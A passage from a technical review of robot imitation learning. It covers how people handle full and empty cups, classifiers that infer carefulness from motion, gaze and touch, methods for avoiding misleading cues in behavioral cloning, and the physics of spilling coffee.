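In *The Role of Object Physical Properties in Human Handover Actions* (2023), Duarte, Billard and Santos-Victor compared cups with different textures and amounts of liquid. They found that how carefully people hand over a cup depends on how fragile, breakable or deformable it is, and they treated individual preference as a separate influence. In *The Visual Perception of Material Properties Affects Motor Planning in Prehension* (2020), 14 people lifted paper cups that differed in weight and glossiness, and their movements depended on how the material looked. Someone who moves an empty champagne glass slowly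 may be protecting it, or may just be responding to its shine.

### Full glasses that nobody slowed down for

People also carry full glasses without visible care. Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues (2021), in *From Movement Kinematics to Object Properties*, tested a similar network live, with iCub's camera and eleven new people. They again balanced the weight of the glasses with coins. The network had been right 95% of the time on recordings like those it had learned from. Its accuracy fell to 65.3% in the live test on the same kind of shelves, and it recognized only 38% of the movements with full glasses.

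It did better on a table where columns stood in the way and the glasses had to be moved farther. It was right 81.3% of the time there and recognized 36 of 48 movements with full glasses. But on a table with no obstacles, where each movement covered about 40 centimeters, it recognized only 2.5% of the movements with full glasses, or roughly two in 80.

This last result may be due to the labels rather than the network. On the clear table, the researchers found no significant difference between full and waterless glasses, either in how long the movement took or in when the hand reached its top speed. They suggest that people may have taken no particular care over such a short, clear path, or may have taken care in a way that speed does not show, such as by watching the glass closely. If people took no particular care, the network classified their movements correctly, and its answers counted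 as errors only because the researchers had labeled every full glass "careful".

The people in this experiment seem to have followed a rule closer to "slow if full and the trip is awkward" than to "slow if full", the rule that did so well in the previous section's imaginary recordings. If a developer filmed full glasses only on short, clear paths, the recordings might contain no slowing for a robot to copy. A policy trained on them could take a full glass through a row of columns at the speed people used on the clear paths.

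One group of people used the clear table and another used the table with columns, so some of the difference in speed may be due to the people rather than the columns. The trials with columns also had longer paths and a different direction of movement. Measuring how much the obstacles slowed people would require the same people to carry the same glasses over the same distance, with and without columns.

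### Slow movements with nothing to spill

One of the fifteen people in the experiment with coins and water, volunteer 8, was slow with everything. This volunteer typically took 2.04 seconds to carry a glass without water, compared with 1.47 for the rest of the group. With motion-capture data, the network classified volunteer 8's movements correctly only 51.6% of the time. Lastrico and colleagues checked the videos, concluded that volunteer 8 was particularly careful even without water, and excluded these movements from their main accuracy figures for care.

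The network in the live test learned from 14 volunteers, so the researchers probably left volunteer 8 out of that data too. This is reasonable if the goal is to recognize care in a typical person. For imitation learning it is a loss, because volunteer 8 provided the best evidence in the dataset that people may move slowly even when the glass is not full.

Handovers also blur the difference. In Lastrico, Duarte and colleagues (2023), *Expressing and Inferring Action Carefulness in Human-to-Robot Handovers*, 15 people handed cups to a robot arm, half of them empty and half nearly full. A later version of the classifier that compares two wrist models labelled 79% of the full cups careful, but also 40% of the empty ones. On three earlier sets of handovers between people, its results for empty cups were close to chance, with between 45% and 50% labelled careful.

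The researchers explain that people have to move a full cup carefully to avoid a spill but can move an empty one however they like, so some hand it over quickly and others take their time. The table compares the live results, where "safe" means the cup was empty or held only coins.

| Task | Weights balanced | Full cups called careful | Safe cups called careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup on a shelf (Duarte and colleagues) | No | 93% | 20% |
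| Moving glasses to and from shelves (Lastrico and colleagues) | Yes | 38% | 7% |
| Short path, no obstacles (Lastrico and colleagues) | Yes | 2.5% | 4% |
| Longer path with columns (Lastrico and colleagues) | Yes | 75% | 13% |
| Handing a cup to a robot (Lastrico and colleagues) | No | 79% | 40% |

The classifiers differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to tell which task makes care easiest to see. A "careful" label is also less reliable than the highest figures suggest, because all these tests used equal or nearly equal numbers of full and safe cups. With equal numbers, a cup classified as carefully handled in the handovers to the robot had a 66% chance of being full. In a home where only one cup in ten is full when someone picks it up, the same error rates would lower that chance to 18%. Even the error rates in the first row would give only 34%.

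Lastrico and colleagues did not let the classifier control the robot arm. They worried that if the classifier mistook a full cup for an empty one, the robot might spill the water and ruin the interaction.

In their handovers, people also reached more slowly for a full cup. Their hands' top speed fell by about 0.2 meters per second during the reach and by about 0.28 while they carried the cup. The hand was still empty during the reach, so neither the risk of spilling nor the extra weight can have slowed it directly. But the giver could see the cup and may have been preparing for its weight as well as its contents. The researchers had not seen this slower reach in their earlier work and suggest that standing up or working with a partner may have caused it.

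A partner can make people slow down when they have no reason to. In *If You Are Careful, So Am I!*, Lastrico, Duarte and colleagues (2022) told 12 people that every cup was empty. A robot arm then brought them the cups one at a time, sometimes with the speed profile of a person carrying a glass full of water and sometimes with that of a person carrying one without water. The participants had to sort the cups by whether each was meant to be full or empty. They sorted 90% of the slowly delivered cups as full, so people make much the same inference as the classifiers do.

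They also took 0.44 seconds longer to reach for the cup after a careful delivery, although they knew that it was empty and identical to all the others. This happened even on trials where they had misjudged what the robot's movement was meant to convey. A video of these reaches would show people approaching empty plastic cups with care, and the cause would be the pace of the previous movement. A policy that learned from such video to match the speed of whoever moved last would be as careful or careless as the people around it.

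All of these experiments changed the cup or the partner, but a study can also vary the person's concern and keep the cup the same. Duarte and colleagues cite a study of people walking with coffee in which those who concentrated on not spilling it walked more slowly than those who didn't care. Both groups carried coffee, so the slower walk was associated with concern about spilling. The comparison doesn't show whether walking more slowly prevented spills.

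### What movement reveals about an opaque cup

Slowness may be a poor guide to a person's reasons, but it still provides information that a camera cannot get by looking at the cup. The classifiers in these experiments used only movement, so they should work as well for an opaque mug as for a transparent glass. When people handed cups to the robot, the classifier usually produced its result about a second before the cup arrived.

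Gaze can also indicate how full a cup is. In *Robot Learning Physical Object Properties from Human Visual Cues*, Duarte, Raković and Santos-Victor (2022) recorded where six people looked while they handed over a cup that was empty, half full or 90% full. People spent a larger share of the time looking at fuller cups. With emptier cups, they looked at the other person's face sooner and for longer. A network given only the sequence of glances identified the right level 72% of the time in testing, compared with 33% for guessing.

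That figure comes from 52 handovers, and the researchers chose the network's settings using the same data, so it is probably a little optimistic. The network also needed about 90% of the handover before it was reliable for all three levels, which leaves a robot little time to prepare. It used data from an eye tracker, whereas an ordinary head-mounted camera, like those that film chores for robot training, records only where the head points. In this study, people's heads turned later than their eyes, and head direction alone could not show whether they were looking at the cup or at the other person's hand or face.

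A robot that receives a cup from a person can make good use of such clues, but a developer training a robot to carry cups by itself has to be more careful with them. Suppose the developer has 10,000 videos of people carrying opaque mugs and uses a speed classifier to label each mug full or empty. The labeled data would seem to confirm that people slow down for full mugs, but fullness would predict slowness almost perfectly because the labels were based on speed. The classifier would probably label the mug as full in every trip that volunteer 8 made with an empty one.

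Labels based on gaze would be somewhat safer, since a person can watch a mug closely while moving it quickly. Footage of someone filling the mug would be even safer.

### How hard the hand squeezes

People also protect objects by adjusting their grip. They hold an egg firmly enough that it doesn't slip, but not so firmly that it breaks. In *A Study of Human-Robot Handover through Human-Human Object Transfer*, Morissette, Baghi and colleagues fitted people with a touch sensor and had them hand over full and empty cups. Handing over the full cups took longer, and the sensor readings also changed with the risk. The study is preliminary, but it suggests that a touch sensor can detect signs of care that a camera would miss.

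Video shows the shape of a grasp but not its force, so some recent systems try to predict force or touch from first-person video.

In *EgoPhys*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the peak force of a movement from head-mounted camera video. The people in the videos opened things like drawers and doors with a hand-held gripper that measured the true force. On 36 test clips, the mean error was 5.2 newtons, or about 30% of the true value, and half the errors were below roughly 3.5 newtons. A simpler network using the same visual features had a mean error of 8.8 newtons.

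How much such an error matters for a fragile object depends on the range between the grip force at which it slips and the force at which it breaks. We can roughly estimate the lower limit from the lighter glass in the experiment with coins and water, which weighed 167 grams, or 1.6 newtons. If a thumb presses on one side and the fingers on the other, friction on the two sides has to support this weight. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the thumb and the fingers must each press with a force of at least 1.6 newtons.

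An error of 5.2 newtons is more than three times that. To be safe against an error of this size in either direction, a robot would have to aim for at least 6.8 newtons, and the glass would have to withstand 12. The breaking point differs from object to object, so a developer would have to measure it. A steel mug would survive 12 newtons, which is slightly more than the weight of a full one-liter bottle, but a raspberry would be crushed.

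The comparison may be too harsh, because errors might shrink with the forces. If the 30% figure also held for gentle grips, the error at 1.6 newtons would be only about half a newton, which many objects could tolerate. But one cannot tell from drawers and doors whether it would hold. When Dong and colleagues computed the gripper's work, they counted the gripper as in contact only when the force exceeded 2 newtons, which is more than the lighter glass weighs.

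*EgoPhys* estimates the resultant force between the gripper and the object, and even a perfect estimate of it would not measure how hard a person squeezes. When a thumb and fingers squeeze a cup from opposite sides, their forces largely cancel, and the resultant force they exert on a cup at rest equals its weight. For the lighter glass, that is 1.6 newtons whether the person is holding it gently or is about to crack it.

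Part of the network's success may also come from recognizing the object. When Dong and colleagues tested the network's parts separately, the part that processed the general appearance of the scene had a mean error of 5.8 newtons, while the part that processed changes between frames had a mean error of 7.0 newtons. Heavy doors need more force than light drawers, so appearance is a reasonable basis for estimating force. But the estimate might be much the same for someone who eases a heavy door open to avoid waking a child as for someone who yanks it. The researchers also divided their 336 clips at random, although the clips came from only 22 recordings, so the training data probably included similar clips from the same recordings as most test clips.

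In *Ego2Contact*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate the pressure at 217 places across each hand from first-person video. The training data pair video with measurements from pressure-sensing gloves. The researchers point out that the same hand posture can exert very different forces at different stages of a task, so the network uses a short sequence of frames and a close view of each hand.

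Each prediction's score was the area where predicted and measured contact overlapped, divided by the total area that either covered, so a perfect prediction would score 1. The network scored 0.57 on objects in its training data and 0.48 on new ones. It was better at detecting whether the hand was touching anything at all, and was right in about 90% of frames for training objects and 85% for new ones.

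Another version, which used an estimate of the hand's three-dimensional pose, did nearly as well on familiar objects, at 0.57, but fell to 0.44 on new ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to how people hold particular objects. Attempts to copy a careful grip from finger positions may have the same problem.

None of these scores is in newtons, because the researchers rescaled the pressure measurements in each sequence separately to run from 0 to 1. If one person holds an egg gently throughout a recording and another holds a mug firmly throughout, the rescaled pressures can look the same. The predictions can show where the hand touches the object and where it presses hardest, but not whether the grip was gentle for an egg, because rescaling removes the absolute pressure.

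Predicted touch can still help a robot. Yang and colleagues adapted their network to a simulated robot hand and trained policies with no touch information, with predicted touch and with true touch. Success at turning a bottle cap was 64% without touch, 71% with predicted touch and 74% with true touch. For passing an object from one hand to the other, the rates were 29%, 33% and 49%. For pulling the cap off a pen, where touch mattered most, they were 0%, 1% and 95%, so predicted touch was almost useless. Yang and colleagues did not test in simulation whether a policy could use predicted touch to avoid breaking something.

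Developers who need to know how hard people squeeze can film them wearing pressure-sensing gloves and keep the measurements in their original units. Filming with gloves costs more than video alone, and people may grip an egg differently when they cannot feel the shell.

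## Experiments on policies that copy the wrong cue

A policy can learn the wrong cue even from the better recordings that pressure-sensing gloves would give developers. Researchers usually test for this by planting a misleading cue. They train a policy on demonstrations in which the cue accompanies the right action, then run the policy in situations where the cue no longer accompanies the right action.

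### A policy that receives its last action

De Haan and colleagues used the car with the brake light only as an illustration. They ran experiments on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, a one-legged hopping robot, and the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs that had already learned the tasks by trial and error.

For each task, the researchers trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. One received the ordinary observation, and the other also received the previous action, either as an extra number or, in the Atari games, as a digit in the corner of the screen.

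The previous action predicts the next one well, because a player who is moving a paddle up in one frame is usually still moving it up in the next. This correlation does no harm while the demonstrator is playing, but once the policy plays, the previous action is its own, and a policy that has learned to copy it will repeat whatever it did last.

Both kinds of network reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, the network that did not receive the previous action as input came close to the demonstrator's score. The network that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the previous action had lower prediction error but still played worse, so choosing between the two by prediction error would have meant picking the worse one.

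De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019), in which two policies drove a car in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one of the two policies received the car's recent path. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-back recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
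| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely (±5.72 with the path and ±2.55 without it), so this result alone would be weak evidence. But de Haan and colleagues cite two other driving projects that also got worse results after adding history. Leaving history out is a reasonable fix for a car with a clear view of the road, but not for a robot that has to remember whether someone filled an opaque cup.

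### Choosing among subsets of inputs

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps every input available and then searches for the ones that matter. Suppose an observation has n features. Give each feature a switch, and write the settings of all the switches as a list G of ones and zeros. A single network then learns

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

where X is the list of features and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so that a feature reads as zero when its switch is off. The network also receives G itself, which tells it the difference between a feature that is zero and one that is switched off. During training, the computer keeps drawing new switch settings at random, and the network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from whatever remains. The result is one network that contains a policy for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of features.

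The recordings are not enough to determine which subset of features is right. One way to gather more evidence is to run the policies. The computer picks a subset, runs its policy for a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each feature adds to the reward when its switch is on. The next subset is more likely to include features that seem to help, and after enough episodes the computer keeps the most probable subset.

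The regression saves a lot of work. For the Atari games, the researchers first compressed each image to 30 or 50 numerical features. Thirty features have about a billion subsets, but the regression only has to estimate a weight for each feature and a constant.

On MountainCar and the hopping robot, this search found the right features. Within tens of episodes, the policy performed nearly as well as the network that had never received the previous action. In Pong and UpNDown, it performed as well as a policy that used the same compressed images without the digit. The search also helped considerably in Enduro.

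The other way is to ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. The computer finds these situations by running a mixture of the policies, then favors the subset that best reproduces the expert's answers. This worked on MountainCar and the hopping robot after a few questions, but it was ineffective in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with an expert is an imperfect substitute for the score.

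The search also works better if each input number describes one thing, unlike camera pixels, which each mix several. When the researchers replaced MountainCar's three inputs with numbers that were each a mixture of all three, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 after trial runs and from −140 to −165 after questions to the expert.

To use the remedy for carrying cups, a developer would have to arrange two things that the simulated tasks provided automatically. First, the trial runs have to separate the cue from the cause. In the simulated tasks, this happened as soon as the policy acted, because the previous action was then its own. But if every trial used a full cup in a tidy kitchen, "slow if the cup is full" and "slow if the table is bare" would earn the same reward, so some trials need objects on the table.

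Second, the reward has to count spills. If it counted only cups delivered per hour, the search would favor a policy that ignores how full the cups are. So it is the person writing the reward who identifies spills as the harm to prevent, not the recordings.

### The objection that this is ordinary distribution shift

Spencer and colleagues attribute the brake-light failure to limited data and feedback rather than causal confusion. If they are right, training the policy on data from the situations its own actions lead to should fix the failure without any search for causes.

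De Haan and colleagues' comparisons partly support this. They tried DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. DAgger had to use the inputs that included the previous action. It eventually reached good scores, but it needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the hopping robot, while their search needed far fewer queries.

They also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, in which the learner acts for itself and tries to match the demonstrator's trajectories. On the hopping robot, its progress was much the same with and without the previous action as an input, so the cue did not seem to mislead it. But the method took about 1,500 episodes, and it never did better than chance in the Atari games.

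Both cloned networks faced distribution shift, because each had to act in situations that its own mistakes had created. They had the same demonstrations and design, but only the one with the extra input did badly. Distribution shift therefore contributed to the failure but can't fully explain it, because that network had also learned a rule that stopped working under the shift.

In practice the two sides make similar recommendations, since both want data in which the cue and the right action do not always occur together. An expert's corrections supply such data only if the robot encounters situations where the cue is misleading, which practice in a tidy kitchen would not produce.

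### A book on top of the target

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the book-pulling experiment from the first section. The misleading cue was the background color, which the robot could not change by moving. When another book lay on top of the target book, the robot had to pull the target vertically so that the upper book would not fall.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing careful handling on a real robot. The book on top was the reason for care, its fall was the harm to be prevented, and the background was irrelevant to both. The 120 demonstrations were divided as follows.

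| | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Target book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

The two motions are equally common, and the rule "pull vertically if there is a book on top" fits all 120 demonstrations. The rule "pull horizontally if the background is white" fits only 100, leaving 20 counterexamples. The policy still relied heavily on the background. It succeeded in 11 of 25 trials in front of a white background.

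To find the demonstrations responsible, Agia and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The advantage is that nobody has to retrain the model without each example in turn. The calculation begins with the 25 trials, each of which gets a score of +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action the robot took, the method then estimates how much each demonstrated action had made it more or less likely. Added together, these estimates give each demonstration ξ a score:

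Ψ(ξ) = average over trials τ of (R(τ)/H) Σ Σ Ψₐ((s′, a′), (s, a))

R(τ) is the trial's score and H is the number of steps. Ψₐ is the influence of the demonstrated action a in state s on the robot's own action a′ in state s′. One sum runs over the steps of the trial and the other over the steps of the demonstration. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the robot's actions in failed trials more likely, even if it looks skillful.

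When the robot wrongly pulled horizontally, it was influenced mainly by demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Each of these demonstrations was fine on its own, but they outnumbered vertical pulls against the same background three to one. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the data and trained a new policy, which succeeded in 21 of 25 trials. If the two policies were equally good, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

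Demo-SCORE, a rival method, filtered demonstrations by the wrong factor. It trains a classifier to distinguish states in successful trials from states in failed ones, then discards demonstrations that resemble the failures. Failures happened when there was a book on top, so the classifier seems to have treated the upper book as a sign of failure. Filtering this way removes demonstrations of vertical pulls, which the robot needs more of.

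A developer could easily make this mistake with cups. Every spill in a set of trials will involve a full cup, because an empty cup can't spill. If the developer removes the demonstrations that look most like the spills, they will remove the full cups, and with them all the examples of careful carrying.

Filtering by quality did not help either. DemInf, which favors predictable demonstrations and does not account for how the robot performs, ranked the horizontal pulls higher because they varied less. The resulting policy was hardly better than the original.

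In a second experiment, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. People had demonstrated sliding it 80 times and lifting it into place 40 times. For the tests, the researchers redistributed the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable without changing how the bin looked. The original policy slid the bin every time and always failed. After the same kind of curation, the success rate was between 84% and 88%.

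The robot could not see the change in weight, so it had not learned when lifting was necessary. It just lifted more often, much as a robot could avoid spills by carrying every cup slowly.

Curation can only rebalance the data already collected. It could work here because 20 demonstrations showed a book on top in front of a white background. The imaginary set of 100 cup recordings has no full cup among clutter, so deleting recordings would never break the pairing of full cups with bare tables. The method also depends on someone being able to watch the robot fail, which does little harm with books but more with hot coffee.

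### Telling the robot what to look at

A teacher can also point out the right cue before anything goes wrong. *CIVIL*, by Dai and colleagues, uses the markers and spoken descriptions mentioned earlier for this. Software finds the objects the teacher marked or described in each image and blacks out everything else. The policy learns from these masked images. A second network then learns to extract the same information from the full images, so the robot needs neither markers nor speech when it works alone.

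The experiments used a real robot arm in four tasks with planted cues. In one task, the robot had to scoop the contents of a pan if they were meat and stir them if they were vegetables. During training, a tomato can always stood nearby when the pan held vegetables, and a sauce bottle when it held meat. In another task, a red button always had a yellow cup behind it during training. The experimenters moved these irrelevant objects for the tests.

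The pan is a good stand-in for a cup of coffee because the right motion depends on what the container holds. *CIVIL* did better than both comparison methods in all four tasks, with 20 demonstrations per task, or ten for the button. One comparison method, Task-VIOLA, succeeded less than 15% of the time in every task, even though it received outlines of the right objects. Dai and colleagues suspect that this was partly because it also used the whole image, and partly because its software lost track of objects when the gripper touched them.

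In a *CIVIL* user study, ten people had five minutes with each method to teach the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They managed about 11 ordinary demonstrations in that time, or about nine with markers and speech. The researchers then trained a separate policy on seven minutes of data from each method. The *CIVIL* policy succeeded more than 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for behavioral cloning, although it had fewer demonstrations.

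This is good evidence that a few seconds of explanation help more than an extra demonstration. It is weaker evidence about causal confusion, because the other objects on the table were in random positions and no planted cue accompanied the cup. Much of the gain may have come from reducing the irrelevant detail in the network's input.

Masking also relies on people to mention everything that matters. If someone says "pick up the cup" and then carries it around an open laptop, the software blacks out the laptop, and the policy has to learn a detour with no visible reason. People are probably most likely to leave out the precautions they take by habit.

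### Varying how each demonstration starts

Developers can remove some misleading cues without asking the expert anything or waiting for failures. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) do this by randomizing the starting state of each demonstration. They used two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-jointed arm to a dot. Each image included a cue showing the expert's previous action. In the cart task, the cue was a square in the corner that changed from green to red.

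The method first compresses each image to a few separate features. It then keeps a feature only if some property of the starting state predicts both that feature and the expert's next few actions. The pole's angle predicts how the pole looks and which way the expert will push, so the method keeps features that show the angle. The square has no previous action to show in the first frame, so its color there is random. Nothing about the starting state predicts that color, so the method removes the feature that shows it.

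For the cart, the method removed exactly the right feature. The policy then did far better than plain cloning and nearly as well as one trained on images in which the researchers had covered the square by hand. For the arm, it also did much better than plain cloning, but a gap remained. Pfrommer and colleagues think the compression had not fully separated the cue from the rest of the image. They used 1,000 demonstrations for the cart and 2,000 for the arm.

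The same check should work for the bare table. If a developer decides by separate coin tosses whether the cup is full and whether the table is bare, fullness predicts how fast the person walks and the state of the table predicts how it looks, but neither predicts both. The method would therefore remove the table's appearance as a feature. If the developer instead cleared the table for every full cup, fullness would predict both, and the method would keep this misleading feature.

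Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations and under several assumptions, their method never removes a feature that the expert uses, though it may keep some that the expert ignores. The method also requires measurements of the properties that make up the starting state, so it cannot account for the coffee's temperature unless someone has recorded it.

### Large models and varied data

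All the policies so far learned one task from at most a few thousand demonstrations. Vision-language-action models train on much larger and more varied collections. Experiments from 2026 suggest that size alone does not solve the problem, though one might hope that such collections contain enough counterexamples to expose most misleading cues.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with two groups of simulated tasks. During training, the camera filmed one group only from the left and the other only from the right. For the test, the researchers swapped the views and told the model which task to do.

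The basic model never completed the assigned task. Its "shortcut degree", which measures how often a model instead performs the tasks paired with the current camera view in training, was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other models, MiniVLA and π0, showed the same pattern. The robot often completed the wrong task despite having an explicit instruction it could have followed, so clumsiness does not explain these failures.

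Kim and colleagues attribute such shortcuts partly to how robot datasets are collected. Different groups collect them in different places, and each dataset has little variety, so a given task keeps appearing with the same surroundings. If they are right, adding another laboratory's data may introduce a new pairing of task and surroundings but leave the old ones in place.

Pretraining didn't protect against weaknesses in later training data either. Agia and colleagues trained π0 further on the recycling-bin demonstrations and on a rope-tying task. The model could not complete either task reliably with uncurated data, but did much better with curated data. They did not test it on the bookshelf.

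A model trained on varied images can still fail often when visual conditions change. Kim and colleagues trained two models with the same design on the same artificially varied data and tested them under changes of camera, lighting, background and image noise. The ordinary model's success rate fell from 82.0% to an average of 38.2%, while the other model, DILL, fell from 81.6% to 69.1%. DILL is trained to predict a summary of how the task will proceed and to keep that summary separate from the appearance of the scene. On the test with swapped views, it completed the right task 58% of the time, with a shortcut degree of 0.05.

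The swapped views are better evidence about whether a model follows the wrong cue. A model can fail under a new camera angle simply because everything looks unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity does not easily explain why it would carry out the other task.

*CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar failure, in which a robot grabs the most prominent object and ignores the instruction. The method computes what the model would do in the same scene with no instruction. It then splits the model's intended motion into a part that points the same way as this default, which it leaves unchanged, and the remainder, which it more than doubles. It also removes some visual features that dominate when there is no instruction. On a real robot in unfamiliar conditions, the success rate rose by 52.3 percentage points.

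In simulation, the method reached 69.1% on a benchmark with seven kinds of change, compared with 53.6% for π0. But Zhang and colleagues built it on a newer model, π0.5, and give no result for π0.5 alone on this benchmark, so the newer model may account for some of the improvement.

The approach might also make robots handle objects less carefully. An instruction such as "bring me the cup" doesn't mention that the cup is full, so the robot has to get that from the scene. A method that strengthens the instruction's influence on the motion makes the scene's influence relatively weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested whether robots moved the right objects to the right places, where a stronger response to the instruction is desirable. Before using the method for coffee, a developer should check that the robot still slows down for a full cup without being told.

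Variety helps most when it targets the cue that misleads the policy. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy to put an object in a container, using 100 simulated demonstrations per task. It succeeded more than 98% of the time in clean scenes. Adding similar-looking objects and containers reduced success to 39.5% on a task where the container stayed in one place and to 14.0% on one where it moved.

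Separate measurements of each stage of the movement show that the robot could still handle objects well but often chose the wrong one. With three other objects of the target's color nearby, it chose the target only 39.2% of the time. When it did, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time and then placed it correctly in 95.5% of cases.

The researchers then pasted pictures of competing objects into the demonstrations and trained the policy again. This raised success to 100% on the easier task and 64% on the harder one. When they also guided the network's attention and gave it pictures of the target object and container, success was 94.5% on the easier task and 88.5% on the harder one. On a real arm, the original policy failed all 40 trials with similar-looking objects, while the version with all the changes succeeded in 25.

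The policy with only the pasted pictures was the least affected internally by the extra objects, but it also represented the container's position less clearly and put things in the right place less often. Chavan and colleagues conclude that a policy has to ignore irrelevant objects without losing the layout of the scene. For example, a kitchen robot that ignored everything on the table might carry coffee at a sensible speed but hold it over a laptop.

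They also trained π0.5 on 231 demonstrations of handling a medical instrument, where the correct container depended on whether the instrument looked contaminated. As with a full cup, the object's state determines what to do with it. In one version, they highlighted a destination in the images and told the model to use it. The model chose correctly in all ten trials with the highlight but in only five without it, though it did the other steps as well as before. Ten trials are very few, but the model seems to have learned to look for the highlight instead of the contamination. Similarly, if a developer outlines every full cup in red to teach a robot about spills, the robot could learn to be careful only when it sees a red outline.

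## Experiments that change the speed of a task

Slow movement, unlike a red outline, might help keep coffee in a cup. Researchers can test this by changing only the speed of a task. They now do this often, usually because they want faster robots. If a robot succeeds just as often at twice the speed, the slowness in its demonstrations was not preventing any failure that the test measured.

### How fast a full cup can move

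The cup in the earlier calculation has a radius of 4 centimeters and holds coffee 1 centimeter below the rim. A steady acceleration of about 2.45 meters per second squared tilts the coffee's surface by 14 degrees, which makes it spill whatever the cup's speed.

To get a travel time, we need to know how the speed changes along the way. A minimum-jerk motion, the smoothest way to go from rest to rest, is a common model of human reaching. If it covers a distance D in time T, then

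peak speed = 1.875 D/T and peak acceleration ≈ 5.77 D/T²

The acceleration of a half-meter move therefore stays below 2.45 meters per second squared if the move takes about 1.1 seconds, with a peak speed near 0.86 meters per second. Doubling the speed of any motion quadruples its accelerations.

This estimate assumes that the surface adjusts instantly, but real coffee swings back and forth. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, treat the liquid as a pendulum. In a round container of radius R filled to depth h, its natural frequency in radians per second is

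ω = √[(gξ/R) tanh(hξ/R)], with ξ ≈ 1.84

Coffee 6 centimeters deep in our cup sloshes about 3.4 times a second. If we ignore friction, the 1.1-second move makes the surface overshoot and tilt as far as it would under a steady acceleration of 3.6 meters per second squared, so the coffee spills. It would stay in the cup if the move took 1.3 seconds.

Slow motions can spill coffee too. In the same model, a cup moving at 15 centimeters per second takes more than three seconds to cover the half meter, but it still spills if it stops instantly. Shaking is worse when it matches the coffee's natural frequency, because each push adds to the last, as Scientific American explains with the example of a playground swing. A tremor of one millimeter to either side, 3.4 times a second, would spill our coffee in about 0.6 seconds.

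In *Walking with coffee*, Mayer and Krechetnikov (2012) had people walk at various speeds carrying cups filled to different levels, and linked the spills to common cup sizes and the mechanics of walking. According to Scientific American, the slosh depended on how quickly people reached their walking speed, not on the speed itself.

Hynninen and Kyrki's own experiment separates the effect of smooth motion from that of slow motion. A robot arm carried water in an open container, also 4 centimeters in radius, and had to make an emergency stop. Two braking programs both avoided abrupt changes in acceleration, but only one predicted the slosh. From a speed of about 0.5 meters per second, the program without the prediction stopped the arm in roughly 0.7 seconds and tilted the water by 21 to 26 degrees, depending on the fill level. The other took about a second and kept the tilt to 5 or 6 degrees.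 At a different point on the path, both programs took about 0.7 seconds, so extra time cannot explain why the water tilted by 8 to 10 degrees without the prediction and 5 to 6 with it.

A robot can also avoid spills without keeping the cup upright. *A Solution to Slosh-free Robot Trajectory Optimization* (2022) describes how to tilt the container as it accelerates so that the liquid's surface stays parallel to the rim. In *Geometric Slosh-Free Tracking for Robotic Manipulators* (2024), a robot arm using this approach carried a cup of water along two curved paths, in 3.75 and 4.5 seconds, without spilling.

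### Slow operators and slow equipment

Much of the slowness in robot data comes from the difficulty of controlling a robot remotely, rather than from care to avoid spills. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *SpeedTuning* that, with a widely used teleoperation system, an operator needs over 15 seconds to cut some tape and attach it to a box, and over 22 seconds to put a shoe on a foot. People do either task by hand in under five seconds. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) observed in *DemoSpeedup* that even operators with over 100 hours of experience were less fluent with robot arms than with their hands, which the researchers attribute to blocked views, the lack of touch, equipment delays and the differences between human and robot bodies.

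In *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) found that operators in a standard set of simulated tasks were about as slow in empty space as during the grasp. Their speed far from the object was between 0.88 and 1.33 times their speed near it, and they used only a third to two thirds of the movement that the controller allowed at each step. If they had slowed down mainly for the delicate parts, their pace would still have been informative.

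The equipment can also be a confounder. A poor camera view slows the operator and makes collisions more likely. Slow recordings could then contain more collisions than fast ones, even if slowing down prevented some. A developer who compared the two groups might conclude that moving slowly causes collisions.

### Speeding up where demonstrators disagree

Guo and colleagues' method, DemoSpeedup, speeds up some parts of a demonstration more than others before the robot learns from it. The method relies on the assumption that people act consistently when precision matters and casually otherwise.

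A policy trained on the original recordings generates many actions for each frame. The method estimates how probable each action is and computes the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when the actions are similar and high when they are scattered. A clustering algorithm then groups neighboring low-entropy frames into "precise" segments. In most tasks, the method speeds up precise segments to twice the original speed and the rest to four times. It then trains a new policy on the sped-up recordings.

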